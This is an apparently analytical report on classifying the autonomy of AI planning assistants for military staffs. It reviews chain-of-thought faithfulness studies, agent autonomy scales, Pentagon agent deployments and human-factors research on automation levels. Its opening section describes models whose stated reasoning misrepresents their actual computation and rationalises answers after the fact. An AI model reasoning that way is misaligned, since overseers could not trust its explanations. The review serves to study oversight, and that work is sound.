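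*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted an answer in the prompt and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though Zaman and Srivastava have warned that tests of this type can overstate the problem. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations done in parallel, but when asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues think the mismatch is partly inherent, because the model computes across many components at once and text can only present one step after another.

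Other researchers looked for the answer inside the model before the reasoning began. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activations at the last token before any reasoning. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, the models often switched and gave reasons to support the new answer, in one case that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar results for a model's choice to call an outside tool. Their intervention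 reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the models often rationalised the change in their reasoning.

For a staff this would be the worst case, an assessment written to suit a recommendation already fixed. But on logical deduction, the task where writing out the steps helped most, the probe of Cox and colleagues scored only 0.69 to 0.88, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in two far larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly need recall, a probe could identify the final answer long before another language model could tell it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's lead was much smaller. The difference between the two in rate of progress fell from 0.417 on the recall questions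 to 0.012 on the science questions for DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.435 to 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

The best evidence that a model's written steps affect its answer comes from *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026). Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had models follow chains of two to six invented facts and state each intermediate result. They replaced the activations at one stated result with those from a run where that result was different, then checked whether the final answer changed to the one the new result implied. In a model with four billion parameters, it did so for 76.9% of the steps, against 83% when they altered the underlying fact. The rate for a smaller model was 54.8%, falling from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step ones. The usual test, which edits the text instead of the activations, gave 88.2% for the larger model and so overstated how much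 its answers depended on the steps. These lookup puzzles could not be solved from memory, so one would expect the steps to matter in them.

It is hard to tell where the crossing-site question falls between these results, because none of the studies tested anything like it. It has two possible answers, like the questions on which models had often settled on an answer beforehand, but its evidence is spread over dozens of documents that are new to the model.

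Reading more carefully would not settle the matter either. Du and colleagues estimated how much each step mattered by restarting the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning. In one geometry solution, two steps looked almost identical, and both began by suggesting a possible mistake. One left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the best score the data allowed. Officers might do better than these models, but even models trained for the task could identify little of what mattered in solutions that ended in a correct answer.

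A more direct method is to change the input and ask again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters whose names had suggested a range. Three tools for reading a model's activations did not help another model predict the results of such edits. An officer can use the method without special tools, by deleting the enemy reserve from the intelligence annex and repeating the request several times. If the assistant still recommends the north every time, sentence 5 misstates at least part of what the recommendation depends on. The method takes time, and it tests only the influences that somebody has thought to vary.

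### How much survives if stages describe the task

A defender of the 2000 model can accept all of this. Parasuraman and colleagues offered the stages as a simplification and said that they overlap in time, so they never claimed that analysis ends before decision selection begins. The stages also describe the task, which requires someone or something to find the reports, interpret them, choose a site and get the battalions moving, however the machine works internally. They can describe the briefing captain's work in the same way, without implying that the captain's brain has four separate parts.

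This reply works for describing who does what. From the profile (3, 2, 2, 0), an approving authority can see that the officer no longer reads most of the reports, still has the formal choice, and must send the order. This is true whether the model settled on the north at the first token or the last. Two coders who agree to rate the officer's task and ignore the layout of the text should reach similar profiles, provided they first agree which stage drafting belongs to.

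The reply is weaker when a designer uses the profile to limit a system. The 2000 model lets the four levels vary separately, which is possible when the stages have separate components. An engineer can disconnect the instruction to climb without changing the traffic display. An officer who tries to set decision selection to zero by removing the question about the site gets a newly generated text. Its first three sentences may differ, and it may still express a preference by calling one site "less exposed".

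It also does not restore the check that separate steps used to provide. On a human staff, the intelligence officer normally produces the assessment before the plans officer relies on it, and others can dispute it in the meantime. In the crossing-site answer, the assessment and the recommendation arrive together, and the evidence on visible reasoning does not settle which shaped the other. Showing them in separate panels does not separate the computations that produced them. That requires the assistant to produce the assessment first, without the question about the site, and an officer to review it before asking for a choice.

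Some researchers doubt that the stages accurately describe even how people work. In a reply to Kaber's commentary, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this may explain why predictions differ from real-life observations. The stages also fit staff work poorly, because officers go back to the reports after seeing the options and sometimes learn what they should have asked only while writing the order.

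Sentences that compare sites remain the practical difficulty for a brigade that wants to permit analysis and forbid recommendations. The brigade has to specify in its rule whether an assistant may call one site better on a single criterion and, if so, whether the assistant must also list the criteria on which that site is worse.

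## How the level changes over a conversation and when the assistant can act

Officers seldom stop after one answer, so a brigade that writes such a rule needs it to hold for a whole conversation. The third classification test is whether the assistant stays at the same level of the taxonomy throughout. Suppose the officer who asked about the crossing sites sends four more messages.

### Coding five turns

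The table codes only the choice of site, and counts that choice as executed when the battalions receive the order.

| Turn | The officer's request | What the answer contains | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | which site to use, and a draft order | the northern site, with a draft | 4 |
| 2 | other ways to get the brigade across | three ways: north, south, or a feint in the south with the main crossing in the north | 3 |
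| 3 | what happens if the enemy reserve starts north as soon as bridging begins | an estimate that the reserve would arrive before the bridge is finished | none |
| 4 | which of the three ways is best, given that | the feint, because it should hold the reserve in the south | 4 |
| 5 | to send the order to the battalions | a revised draft for the officer to copy, since the assistant cannot send | 4 |

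The answer at turn 3 fits no level, like the Fort Polk tool that extracted tasks. The four-stage model classifies it as information analysis, but the stage profile also changes over the conversation. Decision selection, graded from 0 to 3, goes from 2 to 1 to 0 and back to 2, even though the software and documents stay the same. None of the five messages is about the ground, so all five answers may well omit the patrol's report of a soft bank.

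In older machines, the designer fixed the level or the operator changed it with a switch. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, has a setting on its control panel for traffic warnings only. When a pilot selects it, decision selection drops from high to none, and the panel shows the setting. At turn 3, the officer made much the same change by asking a different kind of question.

The officer's wording only loosely controls the level, though. The model's output is partly random, so a second run of turn 3 might end by remarking that the southern site now looks safer, a recommendation nobody requested. The supplier's standing instructions, which the officer may never see, might require the model to finish every answer with a proposal. On GenAI.mil, the officer can also put the same question to any of three models.

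### Adaptive automation

Designers have let levels change during use before. In adaptive automation, which Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for in their 2000 paper, the machine takes on more or less of the work according to a rule. The trigger may be an event, such as a new threat, or a measurement of the operator, such as slow responses. For example, a computer might start proposing manoeuvres when an air traffic controller has more than fifteen aircraft on the screen, and stop when the number falls below twelve. In adaptable automation, the operator makes the change. A conversation with a staff assistant is closer to adaptable automation because the officer's messages change the level, but the officer may not realise that they do.

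With a stated rule, engineers can test the system on both sides of the threshold, instructors can teach operators where the threshold is, and investigators can later work out which level was in force at a given minute. Operators of adaptive systems can still lose track of the current mode, but they have a list of modes. The officer has no such list and can't be certain, before sending a message, whether the answer will contain a recommendation. If it does, the officer can't tell whether the wording of the message, the standing instructions or chance produced it.

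When an assistant produces only text, the officer can read an unrequested recommendation before anything happens. An assistant that can act may carry out the recommendation before the officer sees it.

### What tool access changes

Developers give an assistant a tool by adding a description of it to the text the model receives. The description covers what the tool does, such as sending a message, and what it needs, such as a recipient. When the model generates a request in the right format, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this cycle until it finishes a task is usually called an agent.

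If the assistant has a messaging tool, turn 5 is at level 5, because the officer approves the recommendation and the computer carries it out. But the plan now includes a feint, so the assistant has to rewrite the warning order before sending it. If it does both without showing the officer the new text, the officer has approved the plan but not details such as which battalion makes the feint. Those details are at level 7, because the assistant decided them, acted on them and reported afterwards.

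Tools make the upper half of the ten-level scale easier to apply, because sending a message is as observable as moving the undersea arm, and the surrounding program can pause between the model's request and the action. The assistant is at level 5 if the program holds each message until the officer clicks "approve", and at level 6 if the program waits two minutes and then sends the message unless the officer cancels. It is at level 7 if the program sends the message at once and then displays a notice, and at level 8 if the program only records the sent message in a log that the officer has to ask for.

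Such a pause works the same way however the officer words the request and whichever model generates the answer. The two halves of the scale therefore differ on the third test. A rating from 2 to 4 describes one answer and may be wrong for the next, while a rating from 5 to 8 can hold for months if the pause is in the program and nobody changes the program. A standing instruction telling the model to ask before sending does not provide that assurance, because it is only more text for the model to continue from.

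The platform can also change quickly, and a January 2026 classification of GenAI.mil would have been out of date by April. By then, four months after the platform opened, anyone with access could use the tool announced in the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* to build an agent that performs multi-step tasks and share it with a team.

### One approval for many steps

Suppose the assistant can also read the brigade's files and edit its shared calendar, and the officer asks it to coordinate the crossing. It proposes this plan, and the officer approves it with one click:

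1. Rewrite the warning order to include the feint.
2. Send it to the battalions.
3. Ask the engineer company when its bridging equipment can move.
4. Enter the deadlines in the calendar.
5. Collect the replies.
6. Change the timings to fit them.
7. Send the amended order.

The plan as a whole is at level 5. A coder who rates each step separately would put most of them at level 7, because the assistant carries out each step and the officer hears about it later. Step 6 depends on replies that did not exist when the officer clicked, so the officer cannot have approved its content. In the undersea laboratory, one button also ran a string of commands, but the operator had recorded every command.

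Requiring approval at every step would restore level 5 throughout, but it would take time and attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, leaves open how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping". It also describes a compromise in which the user specifies beforehand which actions need approval. But the officer has to write this list before the plan exists. An officer might require approval for orders but not for calendar changes, yet a calendar entry that moves a deadline from 1800 to 1600 works as an order for any battalion that plans from the calendar.

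### Levels designed for agents

The same essay proposes five levels, defined by the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and carries out tasks alongside the agent and can edit or take over its work. At L3 the user is a consultant, who can comment and request changes while the agent plans and does the work. At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only to get past an obstacle, such as a login screen, or to get consent for a consequential action. At L5 the user is an observer, who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

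The essay treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. Even a very capable agent is at a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action. The essay also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. The ten-level scale doesn't separate autonomy from agency. Going from level 4 to level 5 requires giving the assistant a tool, while going from level 5 to level 6 changes only the terms of consent.

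The essay's proposed method for measuring the level reintroduces capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, it is at L5. If not, the evaluator increases user involvement each round until the agent reaches the threshold. An agent that never stops to ask but often gets the task wrong would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even though nobody designed it to involve the user more.

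Other researchers borrowed their levels from driving. The standard SAE J3016 sorts cars from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, adapted it for agents that manage, prepare and analyse data. They split a task into orchestration, written π, which produces a sequence of steps, and execution, ε, which carries the steps out. At L0 the human does both:

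π_H(T, D, E) → P and ε_H(P, D, E) → O

Here T is the task, D the data, E the environment (databases and other tools), P the sequence of steps and O the output. L1 agents answer questions but don't interact with the environment. L2 agents execute procedures within a sequence that a human designed, and L3 agents also design the sequence, under supervision. L4 agents find problems on their own and work unsupervised, and L5 agents invent new methods.

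*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses driving-automation levels to sort 416 test tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. Its scale has no L0 and starts at L1, where the agent executes single clicks and keystrokes on instruction. The agent plans at L2, adapts to surprises at L3 and manages work across several applications at L4. At L5 it anticipates what the user needs and starts work unasked, but the benchmark has no tasks at that level.

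The table places four versions of the crossing-site assistant on each scale. The last version watches incoming reports without being asked and offers the officer a few options when something changes.

| Version | Ten-level scale | User-role levels | Data-agent levels | OS-MAP levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 3, 4 or none, by turn | L1 | L1 or L2 | none |
| Sends an order after a click | 5 | L1 or L4 | L2 | L2 |
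| Runs the seven steps after one click | 5 for the plan, mostly 7 for the steps | L4 | L3 | L4 |
| Watches reports and offers options | 3 | L3 | between L3 and L4 | L5 |

The scales differ most in how they rate the last version. It ranks at the top of OS-MAP because it takes the initiative, but low on the ten-level scale because it leaves the choice to the officer. On the data-agent scale, it has the initiative of L4 and the human supervision of L3. A brigade that bought "an L5 agent" could get either a proactive adviser or a system that users can only watch and switch off, depending on the scale.

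In the user-role framework, an L1 agent carries out its suggestions only after the user approves them, and an L4 user also approves actions. The two levels differ in how much of the planning the user does, so an approval click alone doesn't identify the level.

The chat-only version could be L1 or L2 on the data-agent scale, because sources place retrieval at different levels. Zhu and colleagues list it among the techniques of L1 systems, while *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the same scale, includes retrieval modules among the tools of L2 agents. In the user-role framework, the level depends on whether the whole conversation or a single answer is being classified. The officer is an operator over the whole conversation, but has no part between the request and the result within one answer. This resembles the essay's example of L5, an agent that turns a single request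 into a finished report.

The driving scales also tie levels to responsibility, which fits a staff poorly. In Zhu and colleagues' account, humans delegate full responsibility to the agent at L4. A US commander remains responsible for what the command does, even if an agent does more of the work and moves up the scale.

### Agents that staffs already use

The agents with a public record of staff use mostly read and report. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that Pentagon workers built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, with 1.1 million sessions by mid-April. That is about eleven sessions per agent, so many probably saw little use. By November the number of agents had passed half a million, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored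 by Google, which supplies the tool.

Many of these may not be agents in the sense of systems that act. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes them as narrow assistants for particular tasks and gives the example of one that answers from a single document, such as the dress and appearance instruction. Such an assistant is at L1 on the user-role scale, but the totals do not distinguish it from one that can change files or send messages.

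A better-documented case comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide. During the war with Iran in 2026, its data specialists sat beside the operations staff and built tools on the Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for combining operational data. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that one tool picked out and summarised the State Department cables likely to affect the command. Another summarised each day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, where four or five people had previously spent hours, according to the command's own chief data and AI officer. Both tools rate high on information acquisition and at least moderate on analysis, but neither fits on the ten-level scale. The specialists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks and aimed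 to have a first version of each within 24 hours. At more than two new tools a day, an approving authority could hardly have classified each one before the staff began to use it.

### Systems in development and proposals

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a more ambitious system for battle management and targeting. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. The department promises testing "throughout development and fielding", and CDAO says the project is for agent "development and experimentation", so the launch is weak evidence of routine use.

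The release also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". For strikes, this rules out level 7 and above, and probably level 6. It is compatible with any level from 2, where the system offers a full list of options, to 5, where it carries out a strike after a commander's click. A defence official outside the programme told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026) that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

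Army Cyber Command is still working out how much its agents may do alone. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the commander described constantly refining human oversight and raised the possibility of letting agents do some work by themselves.

Planning agents closer to the crossing-site assistant have appeared in experiments. The Army took COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. In an experiment described in Small Wars Journal, one agent prepared the intelligence products from the base order, the intelligence annex and doctrine. A second agent combined these with other outputs, much as an executive officer would, and proposed the criteria for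 evaluating courses of action. An officer could check the first agent's products before the second uses them, but the second agent already influences the choice of a course of action by proposing the criteria.

The most detailed proposal for rebuilding a staff around agents comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, describe three models:

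- In the *Networked Staff*, each section keeps its function and gets its own agent. The intelligence agent's estimate of enemy courses of action goes straight to the fires agent, which starts to plan targets. Human experts review the agents' conclusions, which could slow the flow of data.
- In the *Relational Staff*, competing clusters of agents each run a whole planning cycle within seconds, and the commander chooses among their plans. The design depends heavily on a commander who can ask the clusters the right questions.
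- In the *Adaptive Staff*, a small human staff directs a planning agent. Its plans go to operations agents, whose feedback on matters such as logistics and readiness changes the plans again. People give feedback in one loop, and agents exchange it among themselves in another.

In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, on thin evidence. They developed and tested the ideas in workshops with experienced officers, but the ranking came from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which evaluated the three designs against a blockade, a missile campaign and a landing drawn from Chinese doctrine. They did not compare real staffs organised in these ways. They disclose that CDAO supported the work and list Strohmeyer as a director at Scale AI, which was also working on Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into planning at the US Indo-Pacific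 and European commands (DefenseScoop, 2025).

All three designs leave the decision to a person, so the commander's choice in each would be at level 3 or 4 on the ten-level scale. The scale does not measure how much the agents decide among themselves before that choice. In the Adaptive Staff, they might revise a plan once or a hundred times between the commander's reviews without changing the rating.

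## What the taxonomies predict about human performance

Even if a system's rating stays at level 3 or 4 however often the agents revise a plan, the rating is useful only if a designer can use it to predict how the commander will perform. Levels were meant to support such predictions, and researchers have mainly studied five outcomes. *Workload* is the effort a job takes, which they measure with a questionnaire or by how well the person copes with a second task. *Situation awareness* is knowing what is going on, such as where the enemy reserve is and whether the river bank will bear a vehicle. *Complacency* is checking a machine too rarely because it is usually right. *Skill loss* is the decline of an ability that a person no longer practises. *Recovery from failure* is how well the person does the job after the machine has stopped or gone wrong.

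The usual theory links these outcomes in a chain. When a machine does more of a task, the person has less to do, attends to something else and loses track of the task. If the machine then fails, the person has to catch up before acting. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on one part of this chain and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. If so, an officer may check the crossing-site answer well when there is nothing else to do, but not when four other requests are waiting, even though the level of automation is the same.

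The machine can fail by breaking down, as when the network goes down and the staff has to plan by hand, or by giving wrong advice while it keeps working, as in the answer that omits the soft bank. A person might cope well with one kind of failure and badly with the other, and most experiments measured only one.

### Who does what in a control task

In the 1990s, several researchers hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep people involved enough to avoid its drawbacks. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested a range of levels with thirty people in a simulated control task. The levels differed in how person and computer shared the work of monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The automation failed several times during the trials, so they could also measure recovery.

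While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer implement the chosen option. When it failed, people whose choices it had been implementing recovered worse than those who had implemented their own. Having the computer select the option lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

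Performance in these results did not follow the order of the scale. Joint option generation, an intermediate arrangement of the kind that was supposed to be safe, led to worse performance than the arrangements on either side of it. The function the computer had taken over did predict performance, though thirty people is a small sample for so many arrangements.

### Status displays, recommendations and wrong advice

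In 1990, Crocoll and Coury gave people an imperfect aid for identifying and engaging targets in an air-defence task. The aid showed some people information about the target's status and gave others a recommendation about what to do. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) report in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that the aid's errors harmed performance more when people received recommendations.

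Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two kinds of decision aid for pilots flying in icing conditions. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the correct responses are largely opposite, so a pilot who misjudges the location may make matters worse. The 27 pilots formed three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was (information analysis), and one had a command display that recommended a response (decision selection). Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The information was right 70% of the time.

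With either display, pilots did better than they did without an aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, reports stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Those figures don't separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was particularly harmful with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

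The experiment closest to staff work is by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe it in detail. Participants looked at a map of a simulated battlefield with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. An information aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. Of the three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, another gave the top three and the third gave only the best. Each aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

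When the aids were right, people chose more accurately with them, and the decision aids helped more than the information aid. Among the decision aids, the ranked list helped least and the single best choice helped most, with the top three in between. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid.

The three decision aids correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4 on the ten-level scale. Moving from level 4 down to level 2 lost some of the benefit and still left users vulnerable to wrong advice. That vulnerability disappeared only when the aid stopped ranking the choices. A brigade that insisted on a lower level of decision selection to protect its officers would therefore have gained little in this task.

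Parasuraman and his co-authors suggest that the information aid was safer because it put no value on the pairings, so people had to work out for themselves which was best, and because it left the raw data in view. Sentences 1 to 3 of the crossing-site answer also count as information automation, but they replace the reports instead of displaying them, so this experiment provides little evidence that they are safe.

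Wrong advice also caused a larger loss with the aids that were right 80% of the time than with those that were right 60% of the time. People who seldom see an error have less reason to look for one, so making an aid more reliable can make each remaining error more harmful.

### The lumberjack effect

All of these experiments were small. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 such experiments, which three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014. The analysts ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation. None of the experiments compared a higher level at an earlier stage with a lower level at a later one, so the meta-analysis doesn't help in choosing between the reading assistant and the advising assistant.

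The analysts then ranked the outcomes, and gave two systems different ranks only if the original experimenters had found a statistically significant difference between them. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose an experiment had three systems, ranked 1, 2 and 3 by degree of automation, and people did significantly better only with the third. The performance ranks are then 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Two of the three pairs of systems are in the same order on both rankings and the third pair is tied, so

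τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

This high correlation may reflect only a small improvement, because the ranks record whether there was a difference, not how large it was. The analysts used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The table gives the average ranks.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
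| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

The first and last rows together show the *lumberjack effect*, in which more automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The evidence is much firmer for the first half of the effect than for the second. The result for situation awareness only just reached significance, and the result for workload fell short of it. The analysts found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without this trade-off, which counts against the hope for a safe middle level.

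The averages hide considerable disagreement. For Endsley and Kaber's experiment, the analysts recorded a strong tendency for workload to rise with the degree of automation (+0.80), although Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected the option. Both results can be true if automating other functions raised workload. For recovery after a breakdown, the same experiment contributed a tau of nearly zero, although Endsley and Kaber had found that automated implementation made recovery worse. The effect of automating one function can disappear in a trend calculated across the whole ordering.

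The most quoted result comes from six of the experiments, in which the systems differed in whether they stopped at information analysis or went on to decision selection. There the average tau rose to +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The analysts' explanation is that people who choose an action themselves remember the situation better and so are better able to take over.

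The figure of −0.90 is not decisive, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. The other seven experiments that measured it average about −0.17. The analysts also looked for the boundary after they had seen the data. The icing experiment entered the table only through its result for accurate advice, so its 89% stall rate did not affect the estimate for failures. The best evidence for the boundary therefore comes from the wrong-advice experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and her colleagues, which are not part of the −0.90.

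### How reliable a higher level has to be

A designer who accepts the lumberjack effect still has to decide whether a higher level is worth its risk. Let r be the share of cases in which the machine is right. Let g be what the higher level gains over the lower one when the machine is right, and l what it loses when the machine is wrong. The average change from moving up is

r × g − (1 − r) × l,

which is above zero only if

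r > l / (g + l).

If a right answer gains 1 (g = 1) and a wrong answer loses 9 (l = 9), the higher level is better only if the machine is right more than 90% of the time. Accuracy above 50% is enough when the loss from a wrong answer is no larger than the gain from a right one, but accuracy must exceed 99% when the loss is 99 times the gain.

The icing experiment gives rough values for g and l. Accurate information lowered the stall rate from 30% to 18.08%, so g is 11.92 percentage points. Inaccurate information raised it to 88.89%, so l is 58.89 points. The break-even reliability is 58.89 / 70.81, or about 83%. At the aid's actual reliability of 70%, pilots using it would stall on about 39% of approaches, compared with 30% without it. These figures combine the two displays and come from small groups, but they show how an aid can be right most of the time and still do harm on balance.

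Whether a higher level of automation seems worthwhile depends on what the designer compares it with. Suppose a summary of the reports saves the staff two hours when it is right and loses them two when it is wrong, while a summary with a recommendation saves three hours when right and loses eleven when wrong. (The numbers are invented, and the two are right equally often.) Compared with no assistant, the summary with a recommendation saves time on average if it is right more than 11/14 of the time, or about 79%. Compared with the summary alone, it saves one more hour when right and loses nine more when wrong, so it is better only above 90%. At 85%, the summary alone saves an average of 1.4 hours and the summary with a recommendation saves 0.9, so a trial that compared the recommending assistant only with unaided officers would show a benefit but miss the better design.

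The formula treats g and l as fixed, but the battlefield experiment gives a reason to doubt that. If people check less as the machine improves, l rises along with r. Suppose an upgrade raises r from 80% to 92%, and the officers' growing trust raises l from 9 to 19. The upgraded machine would have passed the old threshold of 90%, but the increase in l has raised the threshold to 95%.

Checking the answers can lower l, the loss when the machine is wrong, but it takes time even when the machine is right. Suppose g = 1, l = 9, and the officer's checks catch half the errors and use up half the gain. The gain when the machine is right falls to 0.5. The loss when it is wrong is half of 9 plus the 0.5 spent on checking, or 5. The break-even reliability is then 5 / 5.5, or about 91%, slightly higher than the 90% without checking. Checking lowers the threshold only if the share of errors it catches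 exceeds the share of the gain it uses up by enough to cover the time spent checking wrong answers.

### The dispute over skilled people and complex work

David Kaber, who helped run the 1999 experiment, later questioned the framework behind it. In a paper that opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, he reviewed the conceptual criticisms of levels. According to EE World's summary of the issue, one criticism is that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and another is that they do not address the right design question. Kaber also acknowledged that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. He still wanted to repair the framework with finer-grained levels, arguing that it was convenient and that human factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers.

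In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model, arguing that it could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified it in some respects and elaborated it in others. Sheridan, who had more reason than most to defend levels of automation, was less hopeful. He suggested in his own commentary that a science of dividing functions between people and machines may be unachievable, and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

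In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning went furthest, asking whether it was time to abandon the framework. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone other than students, and extracted the results of those four. Air traffic controllers showed no effect of degree of automation on any outcome. Active-duty military personnel in one drone experiment showed none either. In another, Air Force personnel who were new to the task did worse with more automation, even when the automation worked (−0.82). Only Sarter and Schroeder's pilots showed the expected improvement.

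The four experiments show that the averages mainly describe what students do after a few hours of training. They are too few to show that the effect disappears among professionals, and one of them used novices. Jamieson and Skraaning added a case from practice, taken from a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Several airlines had written policies that put cockpit automation into a strict hierarchy of levels. They abandoned the hierarchy after some experience, because pilots select the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions separately and in combinations that have no single order.

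In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computerised procedure system helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief system, with one manual condition and three degrees of automation. The lumberjack effect predicts that more automation will reduce workload but worsen situation awareness and performance during a failure. Situation awareness improved with more automation, and the predicted changes in workload and failure performance did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

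Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The wrong thing failed. A valve in the plant would not close, but the procedure system that was helping the crew went on working.
- The measure of situation awareness covered whether operators knew which readings were important, and not whether they knew the current values.
- When asked directly about being out of the loop, the operators gave answers that fitted the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these too little weight.
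- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in failure performance.
- It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure.

The first objection is persuasive. A crew with a good procedure system should handle a stuck valve better, and the lumberjack effect doesn't predict otherwise. In a comparable trial of the crossing-site assistant, the enemy would do something unexpected while the assistant kept giving correct answers. The trial would show whether the assistant helps officers respond to a surprise, but not how officers who rely on it perform when it is wrong.

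Some aspect of the crews' grasp of the situation seems to have improved, despite the objection about awareness. Wickens and colleagues are right that knowing which readings matter is different from knowing that a valve is open, and they suspect that the measure partly reflects general knowledge of the plant. But the same crews worked at every degree of automation, and their general knowledge should not have changed much from one to the next. The two sides' papers are hard to reconcile on routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table lists a tau of zero for it in what appears to be the same experiment, but the published article, as Wickens and colleagues quote it, states that the study did not measure it.

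In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues called it an open question whether the effect holds in complex work, and agreed that the 2014 meta-analysis had lacked studies of professionals in realistic settings.

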